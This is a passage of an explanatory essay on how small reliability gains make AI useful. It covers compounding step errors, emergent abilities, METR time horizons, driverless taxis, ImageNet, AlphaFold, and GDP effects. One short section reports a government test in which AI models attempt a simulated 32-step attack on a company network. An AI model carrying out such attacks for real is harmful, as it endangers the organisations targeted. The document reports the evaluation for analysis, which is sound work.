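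## Why can a small gain in reliability make a machine suddenly useful?

A slightly better product can win most of a market because buyers compare it with its rivals. A small gain in reliability can matter just as much even when there are no rivals, because many jobs are long series of steps in which one uncorrected mistake spoils the result.

### One mistake in a hundred steps

If a machine gets each step right with probability *p*, and its mistakes on different steps are independent, then

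chance of finishing a job of *n* steps = *p*ⁿ.

A machine that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes 37 per cent of 100-step jobs. At 99.9 per cent, it finishes 90 per cent. The improvement is hard to notice in tests of single steps, but it gives people who need whole jobs done a machine that usually works.

Suppose engineers halve the error rate every year, starting from 1 per cent, and the job has 1,000 steps.

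| Year | Steps done correctly | Jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 99.75% | 8% |
| 3 | 99.88% | 29% |
| 4 | 99.94% | 54% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 73% |
| 6 | 99.98% | 86% |

For any long job, the success rate rises from 10 to 90 per cent as the error rate halves about four and a half times. A longer job only delays this rise. If the error rate halves every year, as in this example, the rise takes about four and a half years, which is fast but not a jump. Use can still jump if most users need about the same success rate, as it can when users share any other threshold for adoption.

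### The O-ring theory

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven, because the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one booster rocket had failed. The economist Michael Kremer borrowed the name for a model of production in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). Each worker does one task, and *q* is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's mistakes. Output is then proportional to

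*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

Doing one task better is worth more when people do the other tasks well, because the terms multiply. Suppose a product requires ten tasks and one worker's *q* rises from 0.8 to 0.99. This adds 17 per cent of the product's full value if the other nine workers are at 0.99, but less than 3 per cent if they are at 0.8. A more reliable machine is therefore worth most to users whose other steps are already reliable.

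Kremer concluded that good workers tend to end up in the same firms. If two workers have a *q* of 0.9 and two have 0.5, pairing like with like gives a total output of 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while two mixed pairs give only 0.90. He showed that the model fits broad facts, such as the large wage gaps between rich and poor countries, but so do other theories. Like Rosen, he assumed that several mediocre workers can't replace a good one. That is true of surgeons, but less true of software that can attempt a job ten times for a few dollars.

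### A score that jumps while the skill does not

Researchers training language models encountered the same arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper lists 137 such abilities, according to *Emergence* (2025). On a typical task, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then did much better.

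In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, its share of completely correct five-digit answers goes from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. When Schaeffer and his colleagues scored arithmetic answers by how many characters were wrong, the sudden improvement became smooth. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. By choosing a harsh enough score, they also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly.

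The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes the claim that emergent abilities "evaporate" when performance is scored differently. It notes that changing the scoring method removed the jump for three tasks in one family of models, and that the test for calling a result emergent is debatable.

Du, Zeng and colleagues gave a more direct reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They plotted results on two multiple-choice exams against a model's training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. One of their scores, the probability the model gave to the right answer, can change by any small amount but, like accuracy, it began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level.

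*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these jumps as contested. All-or-nothing scoring clearly explains some of them, but Du and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't explain them all. Forecasters could extrapolate a smooth underlying score, but the all-or-nothing score would still matter, because an accountant, for example, can't use a total with only four of its five digits correct.

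### An attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced AI with a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack. Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April, completed 22 steps on average, an increase of 38 per cent, and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

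If every step were equally hard and an attempt ended at its first failure, those averages would imply success rates of about 95.3 and 97.6 per cent a step. The older model would have finished about 22 per cent of its attempts and the newer one 46 per cent. Both finished fewer than that, perhaps because a few hard steps stopped many of the attempts, although ten attempts are too few to be sure. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real attack would be harder.

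### Does an AI agent fail at a constant rate?

METR, a non-profit research group, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times software engineers on each task, then has an AI system attempt the same task several times. It fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the time the engineers needed. The system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50 per cent. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes.

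The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for these curves. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human work, its success rate falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element. With *T* for the 50 per cent horizon,

chance of completing a task of length *t* = 0.5^(*t* / *T*).

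Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. By the same rule, the agent's 80 per cent horizon, the length of task it finishes 80 per cent of the time, should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times its 50 per cent horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
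|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The prediction is within the margin of error for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more than three times too long for Claude Opus 4.5. Both rows come from METR's older suite of 170 tasks.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the risk of failure change during a task:

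chance of completing a task of length *t* = exp(−(*t* / *λ*)^*k*).

The risk is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. He suggested that people rarely fail after the first few minutes of a task because they correct their own mistakes better than models do. This persuaded Ord, who dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. But even with *k* at 0.6, the predicted time for Claude Opus 4.5 at an 80 per cent success rate is 44 minutes, well above the 27 that METR measured. Ord was puzzled and suspected noise in the data.

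A falling curve doesn't prove that the risk falls within any one task. For example, an agent's half-life might be 10 hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half.

| Length of task | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 25% | 59% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 6% | 47% |
| 4 hours | 76% | 0.4% | 38% |

A single constant failure rate that matched the 59 per cent success at one hour would predict only 12 per cent at four. The agent seems to become less likely to fail as time passes, although its risk is constant within every task, because nearly all the long tasks it completes are of the easier kind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of METR's type, however well measured, can rule out a risk that rises within each task. Such a curve can rule out a constant risk only if it is steep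 enough.

Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative, because an agent's attempts at one task will mostly agree if tasks differ greatly in difficulty. In METR's data, 83 per cent of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if the attempts were independent. Zhao found no model whose risk of failing clearly fell during a task. For the five strongest models in the older data, the risk seemed to rise, as it would if early mistakes caused later ones. This result depends on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data, and in the newer data it changes with how METR obtained the human times. Zhao's paper is a preprint, and Zhao says AI assistants did much of its mathematics.

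The choice of curve matters most to users who need high reliability. If the 50 per cent horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, the 99 per cent horizon is about 4 minutes under a constant risk of failure, but about 15 seconds with a *k* of 0.6. Hamilton estimates that telling such curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks.

### Horizons beyond the yardstick

METR's newer suite has 228 tasks, and the best models have largely outgrown it.

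| Model | Release or test | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Not reliable |

The first interval comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* and the second from Understanding AI. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and the suite has few tasks hard enough for the strongest models to fail. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. When METR (2026) introduced the suite, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. As models complete more of the suite, the choice of statistical method also matters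 more. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to a quarter.

Equal proportional increases in the horizon don't reflect equal gains in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than 2-minute ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A small gain in ability can therefore raise the horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, takes a much larger gain.

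METR published a new suite of longer, more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe fast progress that METR finds increasingly hard to track. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have time horizons of about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The models did worse when success was a matter of judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

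### Recovery, checking and retries

A machine that notices its mistakes needs less accuracy at each step. If it catches and repairs a share *c* of them, then

chance of finishing = (1 − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*))ⁿ.

If a machine gets each step of a 100-step task right 99 per cent of the time, and any unrepaired mistake makes the task fail, its chance of finishing is 37 per cent. Repairing nine in ten mistakes raises that chance to 90 per cent, and a tenfold cut in the error rate would have the same effect.

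A person can also do the catching. Suppose someone needs *H* hours to do a job and *C* hours to check a machine's attempt, and redoes the job from scratch whenever the machine has failed. If the machine succeeds with probability *s*, the average time is *C* + (1 − *s*) × *H*, so using the machine saves time when

*s* > *C* / *H*.

If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the job, a machine that fails four times in five is already worth using.

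OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how quickly agents can become reliable enough to save people time. The company estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. A researcher whose checks take 10 per cent of the working time would have saved time by using the agents in both months, while one whose checks take 30 per cent would have lost time in March and saved it in October. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

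Agents are much further from being reliable enough for work that people want to hand over without checking. The author and investor Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that agents reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Claude Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon on METR's tasks was 4 hours. The figures differ partly because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert can do the same job up to ten times faster. The OpenAI figure is also an estimate, which Naam adjusted upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

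Software can easily retry a task, but retries help only if failures are partly a matter of chance. An agent with an independent 50 per cent chance on each attempt succeeds at least once in three attempts 87.5 per cent of the time. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest still completes only 50 per cent of them after three attempts. In METR's tests, repeated runs of the same task mostly all succeeded or all failed, which suggests that agents are closer to the second case. Retrying also requires a way to recognise the successful attempt, such as an automatic test.

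*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) assessed reliability separately from average accuracy, testing whether agents behave consistently when they repeat a task, cope with small changes in their instructions, know when they are likely to fail, and limit the damage when they do. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved much more than overall reliability did. An agent may solve more tasks on average while remaining as erratic as before on those at the edge of its ability. Knowing when it is likely to fail may be the most useful of these abilities to users. If an agent that gets 900 of 1,000 jobs right could mark the other 100 as doubtful, its user would have to check only those.

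### Driverless taxis

A taxi passenger can't check the driving in advance or retry a journey after a crash, so a driverless car has to be very reliable to be useful. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash for every 500,000 miles. In Californian tests in 2015, a safety driver took over from Google's self-driving cars once every 1,244 miles. By 2020 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, reported one takeover every 29,945 miles. That distance fell to 7,965 miles in 2021, when Waymo drove almost four times as many test miles. Companies decide for themselves which takeovers to report, so these numbers are only rough.

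Waymo opened rides without a safety driver to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. Paid rides took off a few years later.

| Date | Waymo's paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | 200,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | 400,000 |

Rides grew fortyfold in 33 months, doubling about every six months on average, but the pace slowed after April 2025. In early 2026 the company had about 3,000 cars, each making around 19 trips a day. Reliability made the service possible but did not determine how fast it grew, and further growth depended on building more cars and entering more cities.

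The safety record is good, though much of the evidence comes from Waymo. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with the record of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. The comparison involves some judgement, because people don't report all minor crashes to the police. It also shows little about deaths alone. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so a company's cars would need to cover around 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is lower.

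Cruise, Waymo's main rival, never recovered from one failure. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

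Waymo's cars can ask a person for advice when they are unsure, which makes the reliability threshold less sharp, as checking does for software. Waymo said in early 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at a time, or one for every 43 cars. This works if the cars need help at different times. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many cars asked for confirmation at once. The assistants could not keep up, cars stopped in the street, and Waymo suspended its service in the city.

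## What followed from the 2012 ImageNet result and from AlphaFold?

In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2020 Google DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 won a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins by a margin that astonished the judges. Scientists took up both quickly. Companies put image recognition into products within a year, but by late 2026 no drug that began with an AlphaFold prediction had reached pharmacies.

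### The contest of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled photographs. From 2010 its creators ran an annual contest to classify images into 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million images for training. A program could make five guesses about each test image, because a photograph often shows several things and the organisers had labelled only one. The error rate was the share of images for which all five guesses were wrong.

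| Year | Winner | Method | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (Toronto) | Neural network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Neural network | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | Neural network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | Neural network | 3.6% |

Earlier programs looked for patterns that researchers had chosen, such as the directions of edges in small patches of an image. AlexNet learned its own patterns from the pixels, using graphics chips to adjust 60 million numbers. The 2012 runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

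Even so, AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011. AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 points in one year, which would have taken 3.9 years at the earlier rate, so the result came about 3 years early. The lead is 4 years if equal percentage cuts in the error rate count as equal progress, and 6 years if progress is measured by the reciprocal of the error rate. Two earlier contests are too few to show which trend is right.

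The later winners improved on AlexNet by more than AlexNet had improved on its predecessors. If the error rate had kept falling by 8.5 per cent a year, as it did from 2010 to 2011, it would have reached ResNet's level in about 2033 rather than 2015. ResNet was the first winner to beat the human error rate of about 5 per cent, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). That human figure comes mainly from one person who had practised on the categories.

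### From the laboratory to the photo album

Other researchers adopted AlexNet's type of network almost at once. The organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), reports that 24 teams entered in 2013, more than in the first three years combined, and that the great majority used this type of network. In 2014 almost all of the 36 teams did. A team from Amsterdam still used hand-designed features to win the 2013 prize for locating objects, but the best score on that task nearly doubled the next year.

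The switch was easy because the images were free, the graphics chips were already sold to computer gamers, and everyone could see the results on the same test. The long wait came before the switch. Researchers had trained similar networks to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s, but they lacked the images and computing power to go much further. ImageNet drew little attention in its first years, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

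Companies responded about as fast as researchers did. In March 2013 Google paid a reported $44 million for DNNresearch, a company that had no products and consisted only of AlexNet's three inventors. In December 2013 Facebook hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the kind of neural network AlexNet used, to run a new laboratory. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and the Chinese search company Baidu hired the Stanford researcher Andrew Ng that May.

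The first mass product came in May 2013, when Google let users of its social network search their own photographs by content, without labelling them first. Google's engineers said they had taken the method from an academic laboratory to users in a little over six months. Google Photos, a separate free service with the same kind of search, opened in May 2015 and had 100 million monthly users five months later. Most mistakes wasted only a second or two of a user's time, but some were harmful. In June 2015 Google Photos labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas, and Google responded by removing the label.

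### Why hospitals still need radiologists

Medical scans looked like an obvious next use for image-recognition networks. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, the senior member of the AlexNet team, said people should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, neural networks would read scans better than radiologists did. A year later a Stanford group reported that its network was better than four radiologists at spotting pneumonia on chest X-rays.

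Radiologists are now in short supply. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the average radiologist earned about $520,000. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. Doctors have been slower to use them. In a 2024 survey of European radiologists, 48 per cent of respondents used AI tools, up from 20 per cent in 2018, though enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply.

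Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. A time study at three hospitals in Vancouver found that radiologists spent about 36 per cent of their time on it and the rest on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If software halved the reading time, the same workload would take radiologists 18 per cent less time. Hospitals would still need as many radiologists if they ordered 22 per cent more scans and the other work grew in proportion.

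A typical tool also looks for only one or a few conditions on one type of scan, and it may do worse on images from a hospital whose machines or patients differ from those in its training data. Even an accurate tool doesn't always improve a doctor's diagnoses. In an experiment, the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists a program's predictions and found that their diagnoses did not consistently improve, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

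Redesigning the work gives better results. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read each screening mammogram. In a trial with about 106,000 women, software sorted the mammograms of half of them, and only those it rated as high-risk went to two readers. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings for this half than for the other, and found 29 per cent more cancers. A radiologist still looked at every image. Hinton has since said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

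### AlphaFold's jump

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Reading a protein's sequence of amino acids from DNA is cheap. Biologists therefore know the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins, but have measured the shapes of fewer than 0.1 per cent of them.

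The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. Teams receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published. The main score, out of 100, is

score = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4,

where *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, *P*₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. The judges treat a score of 90 as equal to an experiment.

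Winning teams' average scores rarely exceeded 40 until 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. Even if the winning score had risen steadily from zero in 1994 to 40 in 2016, it would have gained only 1.8 points a year. At that rate, the next 50 points would have taken more than 27 years, but they took four. This estimate is rough because the proteins differ from contest to contest, but the lead of at least 23 years is much larger than AlexNet's.

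DeepMind released AlphaFold and about 365,000 predicted protein shapes in July 2021. A year later, its free database covered more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science. By about the end of 2023, the database had received 1.34 million visitors from more than 190 countries. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

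### Do scientists who use AlphaFold discover more?

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers whose work builds on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins. They used citations to identify who was building on it, and matched researchers by their earlier records. They made the same comparison for other recent advances, some based on AI and some not, that scientists cited heavily and used in similar ways.

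AlphaFold users submitted 45 to 49 per cent more new experimental structures than the baseline. They published only 2.5 per cent more papers, about the same gain as users of the other advances. Papers that built on AlphaFold received about 29 per cent more citations, but so did papers that built on the other advances. Google DeepMind paid for the study, which the Innovation Growth Lab carried out. The lab says it kept full control of the method and the report.

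The main weakness is that productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. Hill and Stein avoided this problem by counting every structure in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where researchers deposit them. They found almost no change in the total after July 2021.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reports that papers citing AlphaFold 2 accounted for 20.5 per cent of the structures deposited in 2024. If AlphaFold made those researchers 45 per cent more productive, then without it they would have deposited 14.1 structures for every 20.5 they did. AlphaFold would then have raised the field's total by only about 7 per cent, which is hard to see in a noisy series. Part of the 45 per cent probably comes from differences between the researchers who chose to use AlphaFold and those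 who did not.

AlphaFold changed how experimenters work. Most of them find a protein's structure by firing X-rays at a crystal of it and working backwards from the pattern of scattered X-rays. This is much easier if they can start from the known shape of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, fewer than half of the proteins with no known relative could be solved this way, and the share rose by 21 percentage points afterwards. Hill and Stein found that by early 2024, more than half of the structures that had a reported starting model but no close relative were solved starting from an AlphaFold prediction.

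AlphaFold's effect on other biologists is easier to isolate. In 2021, some proteins already had a measured structure, so a prediction added little, while others got their first structure from AlphaFold. Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and compared how fast research on the two groups grew, leaving out papers that reported a structure. Research on the newly predicted proteins grew 16 to 25 per cent more than research on the others, and the gap reached 35 to 40 per cent by 2024. The two groups had grown at similar rates before AlphaFold, which makes the estimate more credible. But proteins with a measured structure started with at least nine times as many papers each, so the newly predicted ones remain far less studied.

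Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold has led experimenters to explore unfamiliar proteins. Sun and colleagues found that the share of projects on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but stopped falling after 2021. They estimate that by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than it would have been on the old trend. However, Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins that AlphaFold predicts with confidence against those it predicts poorly. Structure deposits rose by 41 per cent for proteins with fully confident predictions, but nearly all of the increase came from further work on proteins that already had a structure, and the number of first structures did not increase.

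The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Sun and colleagues compared the whole field with its own past, while Mohnen and Gans compared one group of proteins with another. AlphaFold could have slowed the shift away from novel proteins across the field without having a larger effect on the proteins it predicts best. The trend might also have levelled off without AlphaFold. Neither study shows a boom in new kinds of protein.

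### From a shape to a drug

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change what it does. Developers first establish that a protein matters in a disease, then search for a molecule that binds to it, improve that molecule, and test it in animals and then in people. A prediction of the protein's shape helps most with finding and improving the molecule, because chemists can simulate which molecules might fit before they make any.

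In 2023 the company Insilico Medicine reported using an AlphaFold prediction to find a molecule that bound to CDK20, a protein that is linked to liver cancer and whose shape had not been measured. The search took 30 days, and the company made only seven compounds. But the molecule bound weakly, and the company needed another round of design to improve it.

The later steps in drug development take much longer. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated in 2010 that a typical drug took 13.5 years to develop.

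| Step | Years |
|---|---|
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 |
| Animal tests | 1 |
| Trials in people | 6.5 |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 |

Even if AlphaFold had eliminated the first step, a project that began when the database opened in July 2021 would typically produce a drug in mid-2030. Some projects can move faster. Scientists published the shape of the HIV drug saquinavir's target in 1989, and the FDA approved the drug in 1995 after an accelerated review.

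AlphaFold's errors also limit what chemists can do with it. Berkeley Lab reports that about 10 per cent of its most confident predictions have errors too large for drug design. AlphaFold 2 does not model molecules attached to a protein, although they can change its shape. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, does predict how proteins and small molecules fit together.

AlphaFold has had little visible effect so far on drug research more widely. Hill and Stein searched a public database of 24 million measurements of how molecules act on proteins, and found no significant increase in the first three years for proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly predicted. The estimates are imprecise, though, and drug companies keep much of this work secret. Hill and Stein suspect that biologists must first learn what these proteins do in disease. Research on that question did increase, so drug projects may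 follow.

The company best placed to benefit is Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, launched in 2021. It signed deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis in 2024 and with Johnson & Johnson in January 2026. *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (Robinson, 2026) reported another with MSD on 23 November. Investors put $600 million into the company in 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion that November. The two 2026 financings were the largest in biotechnology that year, according to *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026).

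Isomorphic had not given a drug to anyone by August 2026, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*. Hassabis, who runs the company, said in January 2025 that he hoped to have drugs in trials by the end of that year. The company later moved the target to the end of 2026. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced its latest funding on 17 November, it still described its first programmes as heading towards trials.

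Other companies are further ahead, but AlphaFold had little to do with their leading drugs. AI systems suggested both the target and the molecule for Insilico's rentosertib, which treats a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients reported in 2025, those on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each group had only about 18 people, so larger trials will have to confirm this. Takeda's zasocitinib succeeded in two late-stage trials for psoriasis in 2025. Its designers used computer simulation, but they worked on a protein whose shape experimenters had already measured.

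According to the blogger Dubach, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, compared with 40 to 65 per cent of drugs in general. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 per cent succeeded, roughly the usual rate. The samples are small, but the pattern makes sense because better design can make a molecule safer and easier for the body to absorb, yet can't help much if the developers chose the wrong protein to target.

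### Two years after each result

| | ImageNet, October 2012 | AlphaFold 2, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the earlier trend | 3 to 6 years | At least 23 years |
| Science within two years | Almost all contest teams used neural networks | Predictions for over 200 million proteins, and experimenters starting from them |
| Products within two years | Photo search | No new medicines |
| Still missing in late 2026 | Hospitals that can do without radiologists | An approved drug that began with a prediction |

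The larger of the two jumps had the slower commercial effect. Image recognition spread quickly where people could judge the result at a glance and mistakes did little harm. Someone searching for holiday photographs doesn't need proof that the software works, but a hospital needs that proof and someone to take responsibility for a missed tumour.

Drug developers wait even longer, because they can only find out whether a molecule works by giving it to patients and following them for months or years. By Paul's estimates, trials and approval together take eight years, so a drug that enters its first trial in early 2027 would typically reach pharmacies in 2035. AI could shorten the wait by choosing better targets, so that fewer trials fail, or by finding suitable patients sooner, but knowing a protein's shape does neither.

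## Why does GDP hide sudden change in single industries?

AlphaFold changed how structural biologists work within two years, but it made no visible difference to gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services a country produces. Most industries are so small that even a large jump in one barely changes the total. The rest of the economy often can't change as fast as the industry that jumped, and official statistics miss some improvements.

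### An industry's weight

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, for a small change in a competitive economy,

growth in total productivity = (industry's sales / GDP) × growth in the industry's productivity.

*How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) uses oil as an example. If oil producers get 1 per cent less oil from the same inputs and their sales are 2 per cent of GDP, GDP falls by 0.02 per cent. The result does not depend on how many industries use oil or what they do with it. In a competitive market every buyer values the last barrel at its price, so an extra barrel is worth the same wherever it goes.

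Suppose an industry's sales are 1 per cent of GDP, and new software lets it produce 20 per cent more from the same inputs within one quarter. If its productivity had been growing by 1 per cent a year, that is about 18 years of growth at once. GDP would rise by 0.2 per cent, which adds about 0.8 percentage points to that quarter's growth rate, since American statisticians express quarterly growth as a yearly rate. Revisions to the growth rate can be larger than that. An early official estimate put US growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 1.4 per cent, but by October 2026 the figure was 0.2 per cent (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*).

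Hulten's theorem can understate the effect of new products, because their makers rarely face perfect competition. Baqaee and his colleagues studied Belgian manufacturers and found that a firm's unit costs fell by about 0.3 per cent for each 1 per cent of suppliers it gained, and rose by about as much for each 1 per cent it lost. Under perfect competition there would be no such effect. The researchers attribute about half of Belgium's productivity growth between 2002 and 2018 to firms gaining more suppliers than they lost.

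### When the rest can't keep up

The theorem also becomes less accurate for large changes, because an industry's weight changes as it improves. Suppose 100 workers build houses. Five of them make bricks and 95 do everything else, and every house needs the same number of bricks. If the brickmakers become *g* times as productive and the spare ones move to the other jobs, then

output compared with before = 100 / (5 / *g* + 95).

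| Brickmakers' productivity | Gain in houses built | Share of workers making bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0% | 5% |
| 2 times | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 10 times | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Unlimited | 5.3% | 0% |

Output can rise by only about 5 per cent, however productive the brickmakers become, because the other jobs still need as much labour per house as before. Even that gain requires the spare brickmakers to move into those jobs. If they can't, the extra bricks pile up and nobody builds more houses.

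In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described a similar shift across whole economies. A string quartet needs as many players as it did in Mozart's time, so concerts become more expensive as wages rise with productivity elsewhere. If people keep buying both concerts and manufactured goods, a growing share of their spending goes to the industries with the slowest productivity growth. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, estimate that this shift reduced American total factor productivity growth by 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014, or about 0.3 points a year.

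### If software cost nothing

The economist Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s. Its user is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. He calls such tasks weak links.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantities. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP,

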